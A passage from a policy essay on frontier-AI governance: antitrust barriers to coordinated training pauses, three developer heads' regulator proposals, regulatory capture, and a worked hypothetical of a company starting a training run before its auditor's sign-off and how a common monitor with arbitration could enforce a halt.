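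- **Exempt the sharing of warnings.** A 2015 law lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for AI developers that share threat information, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*.
- **Issue new guidelines.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason.
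- **Ask in advance.** Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a "business review letter" stating whether it would object. The letter does not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing.
- **Require the pause by law.** If Congress ordered developers to stop at certain thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear.

The exemption for warnings has the best prospects, but it would not permit a pause. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported a bill to protect joint work on security. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably right about testing and incident reports, but it is less reassuring about halting training, where the antitrust rule against agreements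 to restrict output applies most directly.

The guidelines are still unsettled. The agencies published a set in 2000 and withdrew it in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. On 23 February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into whether to replace it. A former FTC general counsel, writing for the Mercatus Center, called the inquiry timely. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). When the Chamber, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November about a coordinated slowdown, most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance. One warned in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that industries had long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

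The government has become less sympathetic to the companies' request for a broader antitrust exemption. In September Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The next month the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

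Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but asking for both a law and a lawful pact is less contradictory than it looks, because a company that wants a slowdown could get it through either. The stronger objection is to an exemption that lets the companies themselves decide when to restrict output. Requiring an independent body to trigger each pause, and ending the pause on a set date unless that body renews it, would answer much of this objection.

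### Who should hold the power

The heads of the three leading developers each published a plan for a regulator in the summer of 2026. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* describes what they shared. All wanted independent outsiders to test the most capable models before release, and a single body, led by the United States, that could set standards and restrict dangerous models. They disagreed about who should run it:

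- **Hassabis proposed an industry body.** Companies would fund it and the government would oversee it, as with FINRA. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the process had proved itself, submission would become a condition of deployment in the United States.
- **Amodei proposed a federal agency.** It would resemble the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, and could block a release outright.
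- **Altman proposed an international forum.** It would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which governments are the members, and would use access to models and markets as leverage.

Hassabis's body would have the best chance of hiring people who understand the models, and it could start work without Congress. Its reliance on industry money is also the most obvious weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations article compared companies that pay their own evaluators with the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommended that separate bodies write standards, build testing tools and run evaluations, and that no industry money go to the one writing standards. Nasdaq's price-fixing is a further warning, because it happened despite government supervision.

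Amodei's agency could order a halt without anyone's agreement, so it would avoid the antitrust problem. It would take time to set up because it would need a law, a budget and technical staff. Altman's forum is the only one of the three plans built around other governments, so it offers the most plausible way to include Chinese developers, but an agreement among governments would probably take longest. The plans could also be combined, with an industry body doing the testing, an agency able to overrule it and a treaty extending the rules abroad.

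David Sacks doubts the need for any of this. After the White House ceremony, he wrote that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In October 2025 he had accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) also favoured self-regulation, but thought the companies' voluntary commitments left important questions open.

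Capture is a concern even if Anthropic is sincere, because safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can afford the lawyers and security teams that certification requires, while a start-up may not be able to. Limiting the rules to training runs above a very high cost would spare most small developers. Giving small developers and outside experts seats on the body that writes the standards would make it harder for the largest companies to tighten the requirements later to keep out competitors.

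The US government has shown that it can act without a regulator. Over five weeks in the summer of 2026, it restricted or delayed releases by Anthropic and OpenAI because of fears about hacking, The Next Web reported. Such intervention is a backstop, but a company cannot predict when it will come, and it does little about training that nobody outside the company has noticed.

### A training run that starts too early

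Suppose one of the six signatories of the White House Accord has internal standards that require its external auditor to check its controls before any large training run. The auditor finds gaps in how the company monitors AI agents during training and asks for three more weeks. A rival is about to release a strong model. On 1 March 2027, the chief executive starts the 12-week run anyway.

It is unclear whether the company has broken the accord. The accord calls for controls during training and for an outsider to assess whether they work, but it does not require the assessment to come before training. The company could truthfully say that its auditor is at work.

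The internal safety team and the auditor would know about an early start, as would the directors on the board committee, if the company has set up the committee it only "aims" to convene. The government might not know, because the task force has told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models, and an early start is not rogue behaviour. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists existing duties to tell governments about training, but these include the duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Rivals would learn of an early start only through gossip.

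Only the directors could rule on the matter, and they would be judging their own chief executive while the use of expensive chips depended on their decision. If they did nothing, the run would finish in late May. If the sign-off rule also appeared in the company's published safety framework and California's attorney general found out about the early start, the state could seek up to $1 million. Otherwise, the early start would have no consequences for the company unless it leaked.

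Now suppose that the six companies had each signed a separate contract with a common monitor, after the Justice Department had said that it would not object. Each promises not to start a run above a set size until the monitor has confirmed a short list of controls. The monitor must answer within a fixed time, so that a slow auditor cannot hold a company up indefinitely. Unlike the third version of Alaga and Schuett's plan, no company has to stop because another has failed. The early start would then unfold roughly as follows:

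- **Day 1.** The embedded evaluators see the run begin, and the data centre's records confirm its size. The monitor notifies the company and asks for an emergency arbitrator.
- **Day 3.** The outside institution appoints one from the standing list.
- **Day 8.** The arbitrator holds a hearing by video. The company argues that the run is only an experiment. The arbitrator needs to settle two facts, the size of the run and whether the monitor had confirmed the controls.
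- **Day 10.** The arbitrator orders a halt, and the monitor publishes the company's name, the rule and the order.
- **Day 24.** The company has closed the gaps, the monitor confirms the controls and training resumes.

The halt alone would not deter anyone. An honest company would have waited three weeks, started on day 21 and finished on day 105. The offender has already done ten days of training, so it would finish on day 98, a week earlier. The contract would therefore also need to delay the offender's release. A delay of two days for each day of unapproved training would push the release back 20 days, to 13 days later than if the company had waited.

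A company that started early without getting caught would gain 21 days. If it valued a day gained as much as a day lost, it would start early only if its chance of getting caught were below about 62 per cent. An on-site evaluator and a record of the data centre's use could plausibly detect early starts more reliably than that, but rivals watching from outside could not. A company that was caught would also lose its deposit and bear the cost of idle chips.

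The delay clause is also the most likely to attract a lawsuit, because a plaintiff could call the six contracts a single agreement among rivals to keep products off the market. A business review letter would make a federal case less likely but would not stop a suit like the subscribers'. The companies would have a better defence if the monitor had designed the penalty and no rival had a say in when it applied.

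A company that thought this model would decide the race might ignore the order, even though it would lose its deposit and its reputation. The monitor would have to ask a court to enforce the order, and even a fast judge might take weeks while the training continued. Only a government with clear authority to stop the run could act in time, and it would need that authority before 1 March.
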